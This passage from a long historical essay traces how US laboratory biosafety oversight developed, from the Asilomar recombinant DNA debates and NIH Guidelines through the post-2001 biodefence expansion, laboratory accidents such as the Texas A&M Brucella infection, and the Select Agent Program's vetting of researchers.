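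All this is testimony from people who knew the field well, some of it given years later. Later reviews repeat the claim without adding evidence. A survey of researchers' training would be much stronger evidence.

Antibody tests on Berg's laboratory staff may provide physical evidence of poor technique. After the first Asilomar meeting in 1973, Berg had his staff tested for antibodies to SV40, the monkey virus they worked with. Everyone tested positive, which Yi takes as a sign of exposure, although no one had fallen ill. But SV40 had also contaminated early polio vaccines, and a survey in 1961–62 had found antibodies in many people who had received them. Without earlier blood samples, no one could tell from a positive test where a person had been exposed to the virus. Berg also did not test experienced virologists for comparison. Experience did not guarantee safety, since the NIH had named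 a set of its laboratories in memory of scientists who had died of infections caught during their research.

### Pollack's objection

Janet Mertz joined Berg's laboratory as a doctoral student in December 1970. The group planned to attach genes from SV40, a virus that causes tumours in hamsters, to bacterial DNA. Mertz would then put the combination into *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In March 1971 Berg recommended her for a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, writing that she was "very sophisticated in molecular biology" but had little experience of growing animal cells.

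Robert Pollack, a 31-year-old microbiologist, taught the course and included a discussion of safety. When Mertz described her project, he was alarmed that bacteria carrying tumour genes might colonise a person's gut and spread cancer. He telephoned Berg on 28 June to object, and later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition".

Berg at first saw no real danger, but he consulted other scientists, and by the end of the year he had postponed putting the DNA into bacteria. Mertz had decided for herself not to continue with the original project, and she told Berg so. She had studied at MIT under a biologist who worried about the social effects of genetic engineering. In 1972 she found a much easier way to make the combined molecules, then destroyed them in a steam steriliser without testing whether they would multiply in *E. coli*.

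The planned experiment stopped because a supervisor had sent a newcomer for training, the course happened to cover safety, and the instructor, Pollack, was willing to challenge a senior scientist. No rule required any of these things. Pollack and a colleague, Joseph Sambrook, also drafted a letter to *Science* and *Nature* arguing that scientists should not do a dangerous experiment unless it was needed. But they never sent it because they feared retaliation from James Watson, the director of Cold Spring Harbor, as Pollack and Cobb recount in *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?* (2022).

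Watson was also pressing Andrew Lewis, a young NIH virologist, for samples of viruses that combined SV40 with a human respiratory virus. Lewis wanted recipients to acknowledge the hazard and agree to precautions first. He sent the samples but persuaded the NIH to require later recipients to sign a memorandum of understanding. This was an early attempt to vet newcomers by controlling their supply of materials. Some researchers who signed did not keep to the agreement, according to Fredrickson.

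### From the first Asilomar meeting to the moratorium

Berg organised a meeting on laboratory biohazards at the Asilomar conference centre in California on 22–24 January 1973. The National Science Foundation and the National Cancer Institute paid for it, and about 100 scientists attended, nearly all American. They reviewed the known viruses and found no evidence that any had caused cancer in people, including the millions who had received contaminated polio vaccine. Even with the new cancer money, many worried that their grants would not cover safer laboratories. Francis Black of Yale thought the search for a cure justified some risk, even if "five or ten people were to lose their lives". Watson replied that the dead could easily be people with no connection to the research, and that the National Cancer Institute should either pay for safety or declare the viruses harmless.

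The published proceedings contained nothing about recombinant DNA, which was quickly becoming easier to make. Mertz and Ronald Davis, a colleague at Stanford, had shown that the enzyme *Eco*RI cuts DNA so that the loose ends stick to any other DNA cut in the same way. Laboratories could now join two molecules without Stanford's large stock of enzymes. In March 1973 Stanley Cohen at Stanford and Herbert Boyer in San Francisco used the method to combine two plasmids, which are small rings of bacterial DNA. Each plasmid carried resistance to a different antibiotic, and the combined plasmid was grown in *E. coli*. Boyer described the work at a conference that June. Participants asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the Academy put Berg in charge.

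Berg's committee reported on 18 July 1974. It asked scientists worldwide to defer two kinds of experiment until they knew more about the risks. The first would give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The second would join DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other viral DNA. The committee also asked the NIH to set up an advisory body and called for an international conference. Nobody could enforce the deferral, but Roy Curtiss, a bacterial geneticist in Alabama, wrote to hundreds of colleagues that he was stopping work he had already begun. In October the NIH created what became the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee.

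### The 1975 conference

About 150 scientists, 60 of them from outside the United States, returned to Asilomar on 24–27 February 1975, along with 16 journalists. On the second day, a panel on plasmids presented detailed proposals for classifying experiments. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics of gut infections, asked the panel's members to raise their hands if they had handled organisms that cause epidemic disease. They admitted, rather sheepishly, that they probably all had too little experience. Fredrickson, who takes the scene from a *Rolling Stone* reporter's account, writes that the panel's document became a template for the NIH's rules. People new to the hazard were judging each other's work, as with the flood of COVID-19 papers.

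The conference's most original proposal was "biological containment", which meant disabling the bacteria and plasmids so that they could not survive outside the laboratory. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, led the session on it. This safeguard did not depend on researchers' skill, because the escaped organisms would die whether a beginner or a veteran spilled the culture.

On the last morning, the participants voted to resume most work under safeguards, with only four or five opposed. Their *Summary Statement* (Berg and colleagues) recommended biological barriers and physical ones, such as ventilated hoods, both matched to the estimated risk. According to a National Academies timeline, it also called for training in containment. The NIH advisory committee held its first meeting the next day and adopted the conference's provisional statement as interim rules for federally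 supported laboratories.

### What the Guidelines required of a new laboratory

The NIH issued its Guidelines on 23 June 1976. They were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations they replaced, according to the abstract of the NIH's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*. The Guidelines banned some experiments, including the deliberate release of altered organisms into the environment, and assigned each permitted experiment a level of physical and biological containment.

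Suppose a biochemist who had never grown a pathogen wanted to clone random fragments of monkey DNA in *E. coli*. As principal investigator, she had to assess the hazard, choose the containment level, write an emergency plan for spills and infections, and make sure her staff knew both the dangers and the plan. Everyone involved in the experiments had to learn aseptic technique, which keeps microbes from getting into or out of a culture, and enough biology to understand how the organisms might cause harm.

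Physical containment had four levels, from P1 to P4. A P1 laboratory was an ordinary room with open benches, where the Guidelines still allowed mouth pipetting through a cotton plug. P2 prohibited mouth pipetting and restricted entry during experiments. P3 required controlled access, inward airflow, and enclosed cabinets for open vessels. At P4, staff worked through sealed cabinets in an isolated building or zone and showered before leaving. Because monkey DNA might carry viruses able to infect people, the biochemist would need either P4 and a disabled strain of bacteria, or P3 and a disabled strain that had also passed tests in animals or people.

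Her university had to set up a biohazards committee, later called an institutional biosafety committee. It certified to the NIH that it had reviewed her facilities, her procedures, and her staff's training and expertise. The NIH's scientific reviewers then judged the containment level independently when they considered her grant application. The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee settled difficult classifications and assessed new disabled strains.

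Unlike the loyalty investigations of atomic fellows, this check concerned whether people could do the work safely. It was weakest for principal investigators, because the Guidelines made them responsible for training others even if they were newcomers themselves. A good local committee could notice an investigator's inexperience and send her on a course, as Berg had sent Mertz, but a university new to microbiology might have had nobody on its committee who could recognise it.

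### Review moves to institutions

The NIH first substantially relaxed the rules in December 1978, in a revision that took effect the following January. By then scientists had better evidence about *E. coli* K-12, the weakened laboratory strain used in most experiments. Participants at a 1977 meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, had concluded that it was very unlikely to become a dangerous gut pathogen. Nobody had reported an illness caused by recombinant DNA, although that alone would have been weak evidence of safety, because researchers were still working under strict containment.

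Central review was also becoming harder to sustain. Legislators questioned whether the advisory committee and its small NIH staff could oversee such a fast-growing field. From 1979 the NIH revised the Guidelines about every three months and gave local committees more of the decisions. In 1980 and 1981 it changed the rules so that many experiments required only notifying the local committee. About 80% of studies used K-12, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982), so changing the rules for that one strain removed most of the central workload. Without yearly counts of applications, it is hard to tell how much of the loosening was due to workload and how much to the new evidence.

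The transfer made sense for an experienced laboratory working with a familiar strain, but it deprived institutions new to the field of an outside opinion when they were least able to judge for themselves. Although the advisory committee still reviewed the most unusual experiments, beginners can have accidents with routine ones too.

### Self-government and its limits

Admirers see these years as a success for scientific self-government. Scientists identified a possible danger before anyone was hurt, stopped their own work and designed rules that let it resume. The Center for Genetics and Society's essay *Money and murder* acknowledges that the protocols remain in force in the United States and have influenced rules worldwide. The reference article *Asilomar Conference* notes that others think the scientists frightened the public needlessly. Fredrickson argued that the later absence of disasters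 should not count for or against the conference, because the participants had to decide without knowing what would happen. By that standard they did well, since they could not yet rule out a serious hazard, though their caution delayed some laboratories by a few years.

In June 1976, the rules bound only the NIH's own laboratories, its grantees and its contractors, though the NIH (1976) expected others to follow them. Other federal agencies soon applied them to the research they funded. Companies using their own money had no federal obligation to follow the rules, but many submitted their projects voluntarily, and some states and cities passed their own rules. The administration proposed a bill that would have required scientists to register publicly and privately funded projects before starting them (*Letter from Norman J. Latker to Holders of HEW Institutional Patent Agreements*), but Congress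 passed no such law.

Stanford, which had applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, argued that controlling the patent would also help to keep private use safe. Yi found little evidence that this worked. He points to the race to clone the insulin gene, in which a team at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the NIH's rules by using a plasmid that the agency had not yet certified. The team's members were leading specialists in the technique, so competition is a more likely explanation than inexperience. The case also shows that federal rules could fail even where they applied.

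The conference had left wider questions aside. Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, sent an open letter saying that molecular biologists could not regulate the work wisely on their own and that the public should take part, but the participants did not formally discuss it. Pollack and Cobb describe the concerns at Asilomar as purely technical and about safety, with no serious questioning of whether scientists should do such experiments at all.

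Deliberate misuse received little attention, although some scientists had feared new biological weapons. Peterson writes that these fears were fading by the early 1970s as the United States and the Soviet Union moved towards a ban on such weapons. So the Guidelines dealt with accidents. A local committee might ask whether a researcher could work without contaminating the room, but it did not have to ask whether she intended harm. About 25 years later, Congress added background checks for people who handle dangerous pathogens.

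## American biodefence research after 2001

Weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and senators. Twenty-two people developed anthrax, and five died. Congress and the Bush administration responded by expanding biodefence research, which seeks vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests against pathogens that an attacker might use. Federal spending on civilian biodefence was $414 million in 2001, and the administration requested about $7.6 billion for 2005, according to *Biological Threat Assessment*, by the arms-control specialist Jonathan Tucker. Tucker adds that NIH money attracted thousands of academic scientists to work on select agents, the pathogens and toxins that only registered laboratories and approved people may hold.

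### NIAID's budget

Much of the research money went to the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of the NIH that funds work on infections. The figures below come from NIAID's *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005), a question-and-answer reply to the institute's critics.

| Fiscal year | Biodefence | Other NIAID research | Biodefence share |
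|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | $33 million | $1,744 million | 2% |
| 2001 | $42 million | $1,999 million | 2% |
| 2002 | $187 million | $2,153 million | 8% |
| 2003 | $1,162 million | $2,445 million | 32% |
| 2004 | $1,600 million | $2,542 million | 39% |
| 2005 (appropriated) | $1,658 million | $2,646 million | 39% |
| 2006 (estimate) | $1,664 million | $2,695 million | 38% |

The 2003 figure leaves out $371 million that Congress put in a separate NIH account for biodefence buildings. Even without that money, the biodefence budget rose sixfold that year. It levelled off after 2004.

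The number of biodefence research project grants, which support particular studies by named investigators, rose from 82 in 2000 to 190 in 2002 and 491 in 2003. NIAID expected to support 887 in 2005, at a cost of $484 million. The rest of the budget went to things such as regional research centres and contracts to develop vaccines.

Some of this growth was relabelling. Before 2003, NIAID paid for much of its anthrax and plague research from general microbiology funds, and it then moved such studies to the biodefence budget. Its list of priority pathogens also covered more than 50 organisms, including influenza, *Salmonella* and drug-resistant tuberculosis. A specialist in food poisoning could therefore win a biodefence grant without changing subject, so the number of grants overstates how many researchers were working with hazards new to them.

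### The open letter of 2005

In March 2005 *Science* published an open letter to the director of the NIH from more than 750 microbiologists. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, helped organise it. According to California Healthline's *Scientists Send Petition to NIH Over Concerns About Shift in Funds*, the signatories had received NIH grants or served on committees that awarded them in bacteriology and mycology, so they knew the system well and had a stake in how it spent its money.

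Ebright and his colleagues counted 33 grants on priority bioweapons agents in 1996–2000 and 497 from 2001 to January 2005, a fifteenfold rise. Over the same periods, grants on model microbes unrelated to biodefence fell from 490 to 289, and grants on disease-causing microbes outside biodefence fell from 627 to 457. The signatories concluded that the NIH was diverting money and scientists from important public health problems to pathogens that rarely make anyone ill.

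NIAID replied that the biodefence money was additional to its other funding. It said the administration had already decided to give about $1.5 billion to some agency for biodefence research, and that the Department of Defense or the Department of Homeland Security would have received it if the NIH had not. NIAID's budget for other research grew by more than 50% between 2000 and 2005.

The institute also objected that the letter's later period was eight months shorter than the earlier one, which exaggerated any decline. This is correct but explains only part of the fall. In yearly averages, grants on model microbes fell by about 32% rather than 41%, and grants on other pathogens by 16% rather than 27%. The rise in grants on bioweapons agents becomes slightly steeper, at about seventeenfold.

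NIAID had a stronger objection to the sample. Ebright's team had counted grants reviewed by four study sections, the panels of scientists who score NIH applications. But 21 panels reviewed applications on bacterial physiology in 2000, and 30 did by 2004. A shift of applications from the four panels to others would lower the count even if the NIH cut nothing. NIAID reported that the total number of grants on bacterial physiology had risen sharply when the biodefence money arrived. However, that total may include grants on anthrax or plague bacteria, so it does not fully answer the complaint.

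Across NIAID, the number of research project grants outside biodefence rose until 2003, then fell by about 6% over two years. The institute attributed the fall to the rising cost of existing grants while its budget was flat. On balance, its figures support the claim that biodefence money came on top of the existing budget, but they do not show whether basic bacteriology declined.

The two sides disagreed less about whether researchers were leaving other fields for biodefence. When asked, NIAID did not deny that they were. It said biodefence gave experienced researchers new questions to work on and created openings for early-career scientists. NIAID's count of biodefence grants, which uses a different definition from Ebright's, rose almost elevenfold between 2000 and 2005.

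### How NIAID chose whom to fund

NIAID began in February 2002 by asking panels of experts to draw up a strategic plan and a list of research priorities. According to The Scientist's *Governing the 'Dark Side of Science'*, a new "rapid response" programme cut the maximum review time for some applications from ten months to five, and officials tried to reduce the paperwork for investigators. Agres reported in *NIH to Scientists* that Anthony Fauci, the institute's director, urged scientists to apply even before Congress had settled the 2003 budget.

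The usual NIH panels reviewed biodefence projects that scientists proposed themselves, alongside all other applications. For calls on particular subjects, NIAID set money aside and convened special panels. In 2004, 25.9% of biodefence applications succeeded, compared with 23.5% of others. Biodefence applications had grown almost as fast as funding. The 316 biodefence awards that year imply about 1,200 applications, a quarter of all those the institute received.

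NIH grant applications usually have to include preliminary data, meaning results from pilot experiments. NIAID relaxed this requirement for the Regional Centers of Excellence, groups of universities that shared laboratories and research programmes. Choi reports in *New biodefense research grants allocated* that the institute relied more on applicants' ideas and track records for eight new centres, which were to receive $350 million over five years. The NIH official Rona Hirschberg told Choi that the institute had wanted "to encourage people to move into the field of biodefense research".

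Preliminary data help reviewers judge whether an idea will work, but they also show that the applicant's laboratory has handled the organism or something like it. Newcomers cannot easily supply such data, so dropping the requirement was a sensible way to recruit them. Dropping it also removed a rough indication of experience, and a good track record with harmless bacteria was no substitute for that experience.

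A committee of the National Academies reported that by 2008 there were eleven centres, with nearly 500 principal investigators at almost 300 institutions, and that most of the investigators were new to biodefence. The excerpted figures do not separate those who were new to dangerous pathogens from those who had, for example, spent years on tuberculosis. But principal investigators run laboratories and train their staff, so those who were new to a pathogen had to train others in work they were still learning themselves. The biochemists whom the 1976 recombinant DNA rules made responsible for training had the same difficulty.

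The centres also brought in people with less experience of any kind. An NIH grant abstract listed on Grantome describes a career development programme that aimed to recruit early-career investigators into research on potential biothreat pathogens. The programme gave awards to junior faculty who were still choosing a specialty. Recruiting junior researchers fits Myers's finding that established scientists need a lot of money to change direction, but it increased the need for supervision.

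### The growth of high-containment laboratories

NIAID's expert advisers said in 2002 that a lack of BSL-3 and BSL-4 space was a major barrier to research, according to Infection Control Today's *Large Tularemia Vaccine Contracts Among New NIAID Biodefense Awards*. The institute then helped pay for 13 regional BSL-3 laboratories at universities and two national BSL-4 laboratories, in Boston and in Galveston, Texas.

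The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, described the results in *High-Containment Biosafety Laboratories* (2007). For most of the previous 50 years, only two American sites had BSL-4 laboratories: the Army's research institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta. Three more opened between 1990 and 2000. By October 2007, GAO had counted 15 in operation, under construction or planned. Nine belonged to the federal government, four to universities, one to a state and one to a private organisation.

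There were far more BSL-3 laboratories. GAO found 1,356 registered to work with select agents, two thirds of them outside the federal government. Universities had 487, slightly more than federal agencies. State public health departments increased their BSL-3 laboratories from 69 in 2001 to 139 in 2003.

Nobody knew how many BSL-3 laboratories the country had. GAO surveyed twelve federal departments and agencies that owned, funded, regulated or used high-containment laboratories, and none was responsible for counting them nationwide. The FBI needed to know where the laboratories were for forensic investigations, and some intelligence agencies worried that terrorists could misuse them.

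The law explains much of this ignorance. A laboratory had to register if it held select agents, but in 2007 the list left out many dangerous microbes, including the SARS coronavirus and the tuberculosis bacterium. A company or university that worked only with unlisted microbes and used no federal money could open a BSL-3 laboratory without telling any of the agencies. Counting was also difficult because "laboratory" could mean a building or one of several rooms inside it, and some owners built to BSL-3 standard in case they needed it later but worked at BSL-2.

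Even with a complete list, no one would have known whether the country was running too much risk. Each registered institution had to assess the hazards of its own laboratories, but no agency had to add them up. A small risk of an escape that is acceptable at one site may be unacceptable when hundreds of sites each take it. For example, if every laboratory had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident each year, a country with 50 laboratories could expect one accident every 20 years, and a country with 1,356 could expect more than one a year.

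GAO also worried about maintenance. NIAID had contributed to the design and construction of the new university laboratories but left the universities to pay for running them. Filters, seals and drains wear out, so a university whose budget shrank might be unable to afford to keep its laboratory safe. The NIH later paid operating costs at the two national BSL-4 laboratories, including maintenance, security and compliance with safety rules.

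GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009) recommended that the White House choose a single body to determine how many laboratories the country needed, how many it had and what risk they posed together. The National Security Staff, the White House office responsible, disagreed when it replied in 2012, and GAO closed the recommendation as not implemented. In 2013 GAO reported that the government had still not assessed the national need. The health and agriculture departments did act on other advice in 2010, when they clarified which exposures laboratories had to report and opened a hotline for anonymous reports of safety problems.

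### Texas A&M University

On 9 February 2006, a laboratory worker at Texas A&M University helped colleagues with an experiment that involved spraying *Brucella* bacteria into the air of a sealed chamber. They had asked her because she knew how to operate the chamber. *Brucella* infects livestock, and in people it causes brucellosis, a flu-like illness that can spread to the nervous system or the heart.

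She was highly qualified by most standards. She had a doctorate in medical sciences, had directed a BSL-2 laboratory for five years and regularly worked with the tuberculosis bacterium using BSL-3 procedures. But she had never worked with *Brucella* and had no approval to do so, and the university had not given her the training that federal rules required for handling it. Colleagues escorted her during the experiment, but the CDC later decided that her presence was still unlawful.

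She took the precautions she knew from tuberculosis, which people normally catch by inhaling the bacteria. She wore a respirator, and her loose-fitting protective glasses would have been adequate against that disease. But *Brucella* can also enter the body through the eyes, and investigators concluded that it did so while she was cleaning the chamber.

Nobody noticed the infection at the time. CDC inspectors made a routine visit thirteen days later and recorded 47 departures from the rules, but they had no way of knowing about it. The worker fell ill more than six weeks after the experiment, and her doctor thought she had flu. When a specialist found an unknown microbe in her blood, the worker remembered the *Brucella* experiment. A state laboratory confirmed the diagnosis on 16 April, about nine weeks after the exposure. She had been meeting people as usual for much of that time. Brucellosis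 rarely passes from person to person, but a more contagious disease could have spread.

University officials learned of the diagnosis but did not report it to the CDC, although the law required them to. In November 2006 GAO's auditors met everyone in the administration who knew about the case and asked whether any worker had been exposed to a select agent, but the officials did not mention the infected worker. The infection became public only in 2007, after the Sunshine Project, a group that monitored biodefence research, found it in documents obtained under freedom of information law and pressed the university to report it.

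GAO did not establish why the officials kept quiet. It noted that institutions fear bad publicity and the loss of grants, and that colleagues tend to blame an infected worker for the accident. Inexperience may have contributed, though it does not explain why a whole group of officials failed to answer a direct question. The university's biosafety officer was an industrial hygienist with no training in biosafety, who had taken on the job when his predecessor retired. He was also deputy to the official responsible for select agents, but told GAO he did not know what the duties were.

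CDC investigators then found records showing that several workers in another laboratory had high levels of antibodies to *Coxiella burnetii*, which causes Q fever. The university argued that the workers could have been exposed elsewhere. One had previously worked in a clinical laboratory in China, and another said that an exposure many years earlier had left his levels permanently high. The CDC thought the exposures had happened at Texas A&M. Antibody tests on Berg's staff in 1973 had raised similar doubts. The university decided to count an exposure only when someone had symptoms, and stopped reporting raised antibody levels. CDC officials thought this unwise because waiting for symptoms could endanger the worker and, if the disease was contagious, other people.

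Investigators also found that vials and infected animals were missing, and that Texas A&M had never had permission to spray *Brucella* into the air. On 20 April 2007 the CDC ordered the university to stop its *Brucella* work in the affected laboratory and all spraying of select agents. It later extended the order to all work with select agents on campus, the first time it had stopped such work at an entire institution. In February 2008 the university agreed to pay $1 million to settle the case.

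The infection shows that a senior scientist can still be a newcomer to a particular pathogen. Her skill with tuberculosis may have given her false confidence, and an hour's instruction on how *Brucella* enters the body might have led her to change her glasses. But better training would have solved only part of the problem, because the experiment had not been approved. Project review should have stopped it no matter who was operating the chamber.

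Training was also an issue at Boston University, where three researchers caught tularaemia, a serious bacterial disease, in 2004. They were working at BSL-2 with what they believed was a harmless strain. In an account from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reproduced on the political blog Daily Kos, Fauci blames an investigator who had not followed the protocol or undergone the training. Fauci had a reason to stress individual error, because he was defending the university's plan to build one of the BSL-4 laboratories his institute was funding. But by giving this explanation, he also conceded that training could not be taken for granted in a laboratory working with a dangerous microbe.

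### Failures at established laboratories

Experienced institutions had accidents too. In June 2007 lightning struck near the CDC's new BSL-4 building in Atlanta, and main and backup power failed for about an hour, shutting down the system that keeps air flowing inwards so that microbes cannot escape. Construction workers next door had earlier cut a buried grounding cable, and no one at the CDC had noticed. The building did not yet contain live pathogens. Two months later, foot-and-mouth disease appeared on farms near Pirbright in England, where several laboratories had long worked with the virus. Investigators suspected that it had leaked from old, cracked drains and left the site on muddy vehicles. Better maintenance might have prevented both failures, but more careful scientists could not have prevented either.

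More serious lapses came to light at federal laboratories in 2014. In June the CDC announced that about 75 of its staff in Atlanta might have been exposed to live anthrax bacteria (Grant, *Dozens of Researchers Exposed to Anthrax*). Nobody developed anthrax. One of the CDC's high-containment laboratories had tried to kill the bacteria, then sent samples to colleagues in laboratories not equipped for live ones. The CDC's internal inquiry found that the laboratory had not shown that its method worked and had no approved written plan for the study.

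In July, government scientists found vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s in a storage room on the NIH campus in Maryland. Officially, the virus existed only at the CDC and one laboratory in Russia. The CDC also disclosed that its influenza laboratory had accidentally contaminated a mild bird flu virus with the deadly H5N1 strain and sent the mixture to another federal laboratory. Staff had discovered the mistake about six weeks before they told the agency's leaders.

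The CDC regulated other institutions' work with select agents and had shut down research at Texas A&M for failing to report exposures. Its own lapses in 2014 are strong evidence that an institution's experience does not guarantee safe practice or prompt reporting. They are weaker evidence about individuals' experience, because a long-established laboratory also employs beginners. The smallpox vials point to a hazard peculiar to old institutions, which accumulate material that nobody remembers storing. The White House responded to these incidents by asking two government advisory bodies to review the rules, as the former NIH official Carrie Wolinetz (2024) told a Senate committee.

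### Critics and defenders of the expansion

Critics thought the expansion had created more danger than it removed. In *Biohazard*, Klotz and Sylvester (2009) put the programme's cost at $50–60 billion and the number of laboratories working on pathogens at more than 1,000. They argued that the race for countermeasures might have made a bioterrorist attack more likely and had made international cooperation harder. Tucker wrote that an attack could become more likely because a larger pool of researchers might include a few spies, terrorist sympathisers or sociopaths, and background checks would catch only some of them. He noted that past leaks of sensitive material had come mainly from trusted insiders. The FBI later concluded that an experienced Army anthrax researcher had sent the 2001 letters, which supports Tucker's concern about insiders but not the idea that newcomers are the most dangerous.

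Martin Hugh-Jones, who had studied anthrax for many years at Louisiana State University, said in 2004 that anthrax researchers used to know each other by first name, but that he now saw many names he had never heard of. He expected more accidents and attacks because more people were involved, according to an interview quoted on Daily Kos. When the field was small, a researcher's reputation had served as informal vetting, but this stopped working as the field grew.

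Defenders replied that the country could not develop countermeasures without new people and buildings. In 2000 NIAID supported only 82 biodefence research grants. Even if all those investigators had been excellent supervisors, they could not have produced vaccines and drugs for dozens of pathogens by themselves. The institute pointed out that influenza researchers had helped when SARS appeared in 2003, and it expected scientists to keep moving between biodefence and other research on infections. It also reported that research on several common diseases had grown partly because of biodefence money. Spending on *Salmonella* research, for example, rose by 270% between 2000 and 2004.

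This is a good case for recruiting newcomers, but it does not show that the country needed so many laboratories so quickly, or that anyone had arranged enough supervision. NIAID's reply to the open letter dealt with budgets and grants and did not discuss laboratory safety. The critics Klotz and Sylvester claimed that the programme increased the risk of an attack, but that depends on how likely an attack was before 2001, which nobody knew. Pearson (2007) made a more modest proposal, asking Congress to require a national assessment of the need for more laboratories and staff and the risks of adding them. The assessment would have tested both sides' claims. GAO made a very similar recommendation two years later, which the White House rejected.

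### Accident rates and experience

Experts told GAO in 2007 that every high-containment laboratory carries some risk from human error, and that the risk is greater in new laboratories with less experience. This is plausible and fits what happened to the worker at Texas A&M. But GAO's testimony gives no accident rates for new and old laboratories, or for new and experienced staff, so the claim rests on expert opinion.

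Calculating those rates would require records of how long each person had worked with each pathogen and a reliable count of accidents. Texas A&M's year-long failure to report suggests that official counts miss some accidents. Experts could not tell GAO whether the university's failures were "the tip of the iceberg or the iceberg". Changes in reporting also distort comparisons over time. After the government clarified the definition of exposure in 2010, a rise in reports could have come from better reporting rather than worse practice.

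Serious infections are also too rare to reveal a small difference in risk between newcomers and veterans. In September 2009, 13,609 people had approval to work with select agents or were otherwise registered with the programme, according to the National Academies. If half were newcomers, and a serious infection struck 1 in 10,000 veterans and 2 in 10,000 newcomers each year, one would expect about 7 infections among veterans and 14 among newcomers over ten years. But if both groups had the same risk, newcomers would still have at least 14 of the 21 infections about one time in ten. Even a decade of perfect records might therefore not be enough to tell whether newcomers' risk was twice as high. Near misses, such as torn gloves and small spills, are more common and could reveal a difference sooner, but only if people report them.

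## The US Select Agent Program

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio laboratory worker with white-supremacist ties, ordered plague bacteria by mail from a collection that supplied microbes to researchers. Owning them was legal, so prosecutors charged him with fraud over how he had described himself in the order. Congress responded in 1996 by requiring controls on shipments of dangerous pathogens, but laboratories that neither sent nor received them did not have to register. The anthrax letters of 2001 led to much stricter laws. The USA PATRIOT Act of that year barred certain people, such as those with serious criminal convictions, from possessing select agents. A 2002 law required every laboratory holding a select agent to register and anyone seeking access to pass an FBI check. The CDC and the Department of Agriculture jointly run the resulting Federal Select Agent Program.

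The checks began just as biodefence money was rising fastest, and the government could not finish them on time. According to the Federal Register, the two agencies changed their rules on 3 November 2003 to allow provisional access for people whose paperwork arrived by 12 November. This gave the Attorney General more time, but it also let some people handle select agents before the FBI had finished checking them.

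### From job offer to plague laboratory

Suppose a bacteriologist has spent ten years studying harmless strains of *E. coli*, and a university hires her to work on the plague bacterium, *Yersinia pestis*. She knows bacteriology well but is a newcomer to this hazard.

The university must first register. To apply, it lists the agents it wants, the rooms, the planned work and everyone who will have access, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's annual report for 2024. Inspectors visit to confirm the details, and the program issues a certificate once the university meets every requirement. This can take years. The program had 15 new applications to consider in 2024 and approved seven, one of which had been waiting since 2019. A registered institution only has to amend its certificate to add a room, a pathogen or a person, so the process is harder for a new organisation than for a new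 employee at a registered one.

The university also decides whether the bacteriologist needs access. Under the U.S. Code, a laboratory may give access only to people it has determined have a "legitimate need" to handle the agents. Even being able to get into the freezers counts as access and requires approval, according to *Security Risk Assessments*, an official page of questions and answers.

She then completes a form for the FBI and supplies her fingerprints. The FBI's Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group searches electronic records for anything that would legally bar her from access. She would fail if she had been convicted of or were under indictment for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, were a fugitive, used illegal drugs, were in the country unlawfully, or had a dishonourable discharge from the armed forces. A court's finding of mental incapacity or a past commitment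 to a mental institution would also bar her. So would citizenship of a country on the US list of state sponsors of terrorism, unless she were a permanent US resident. The government can also refuse anyone it reasonably suspects of terrorism or of acting for a foreign power.

The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Inspection of the FBI's Security Risk Assessment Program* (2005) explains that the law gives the final decision to the department that regulates the agent, not to the FBI. An approval lasts three years.

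Before she starts, the university must train her in biosafety, security and emergency procedures, and repeat the training every year. Federal rules require the training to suit her work, and the university must record how it checked that she understood it.

Because plague is a Tier 1 agent, she also needs a suitability assessment. Tier 1 covers the agents that pose the greatest risk of deliberate misuse, including those that cause anthrax, smallpox and Ebola. The rules let her employer choose the method. A university might confirm her degrees, call former supervisors, search more criminal records and interview her. The assessment continues after she starts work. Her colleagues must have a way to report worrying behaviour, and she must report changes in her life that could affect her ability to work safely.

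Inspectors return at least every three years or so, sometimes without warning. In 2024 they made 196 inspections in a system of 230 registered institutions, 119 of which could hold Tier 1 agents. In 2025 they took an average of 19 business days to issue a final report, according to a Federal Select Agent Program summary, so a laboratory usually learns of its faults within a month of an inspection.

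### Approvals and refusals

At the end of 2024, 8,902 people had approval to work with select agents, about a third fewer than in the National Academies' slightly broader count for 2009.

During 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program granted 4,210 approvals, including renewals, and refused 18 people, or one for every 234 approvals. Seven were in the country unlawfully, six had convictions, three used illegal drugs, one was under indictment and one had a legal finding of mental incapacity. Four appealed, and all lost. The Federal Select Agent Program (2024) reported 17 refusals for 2023, and the annual total ranged from 10 to 30 between 2015 and 2023.

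So few refusals make it hard to tell how well the check works. People with criminal records may not apply, and employers may screen them out first. The reasons for refusal in 2024 were ordinary, and none suggests that the FBI had found someone planning an attack.

The FBI checks the bacteriologist against databases that don't show whether she can work safely with plague, so she could pass without ever having opened a culture of a dangerous microbe. Federal rules require everyone with access to have suitable education, training or experience, but her employer decides what is suitable. Inspectors can read her training record and may notice poor practice during a visit, but they do not test her skills as an aviation authority would test a pilot's.

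Most reported possible exposures happen outside the vetted laboratories. In 2024 the program received 273 reports of releases, which include spills, needlesticks and other events that may expose a worker. Registered institutions sent 83, and unregistered ones, such as hospital laboratories, sent 190. Of the 945 people who received medical monitoring or treatment afterwards, 876 worked at unregistered institutions. Nobody fell ill from these releases. A typical case at an unregistered institution might involve a technician who opens a patient's sample on an ordinary bench and learns days later that it contained a select agent. Vetting could not have helped these workers because nobody knew they would be handling a select agent.

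Registered laboratories also lose track of material. The program received nine reports of losses in 2024 and none of theft. In one case the laboratory later found the material. Poor record-keeping explained the other eight, as it did most of the uranium missing from Argonne in 1949.

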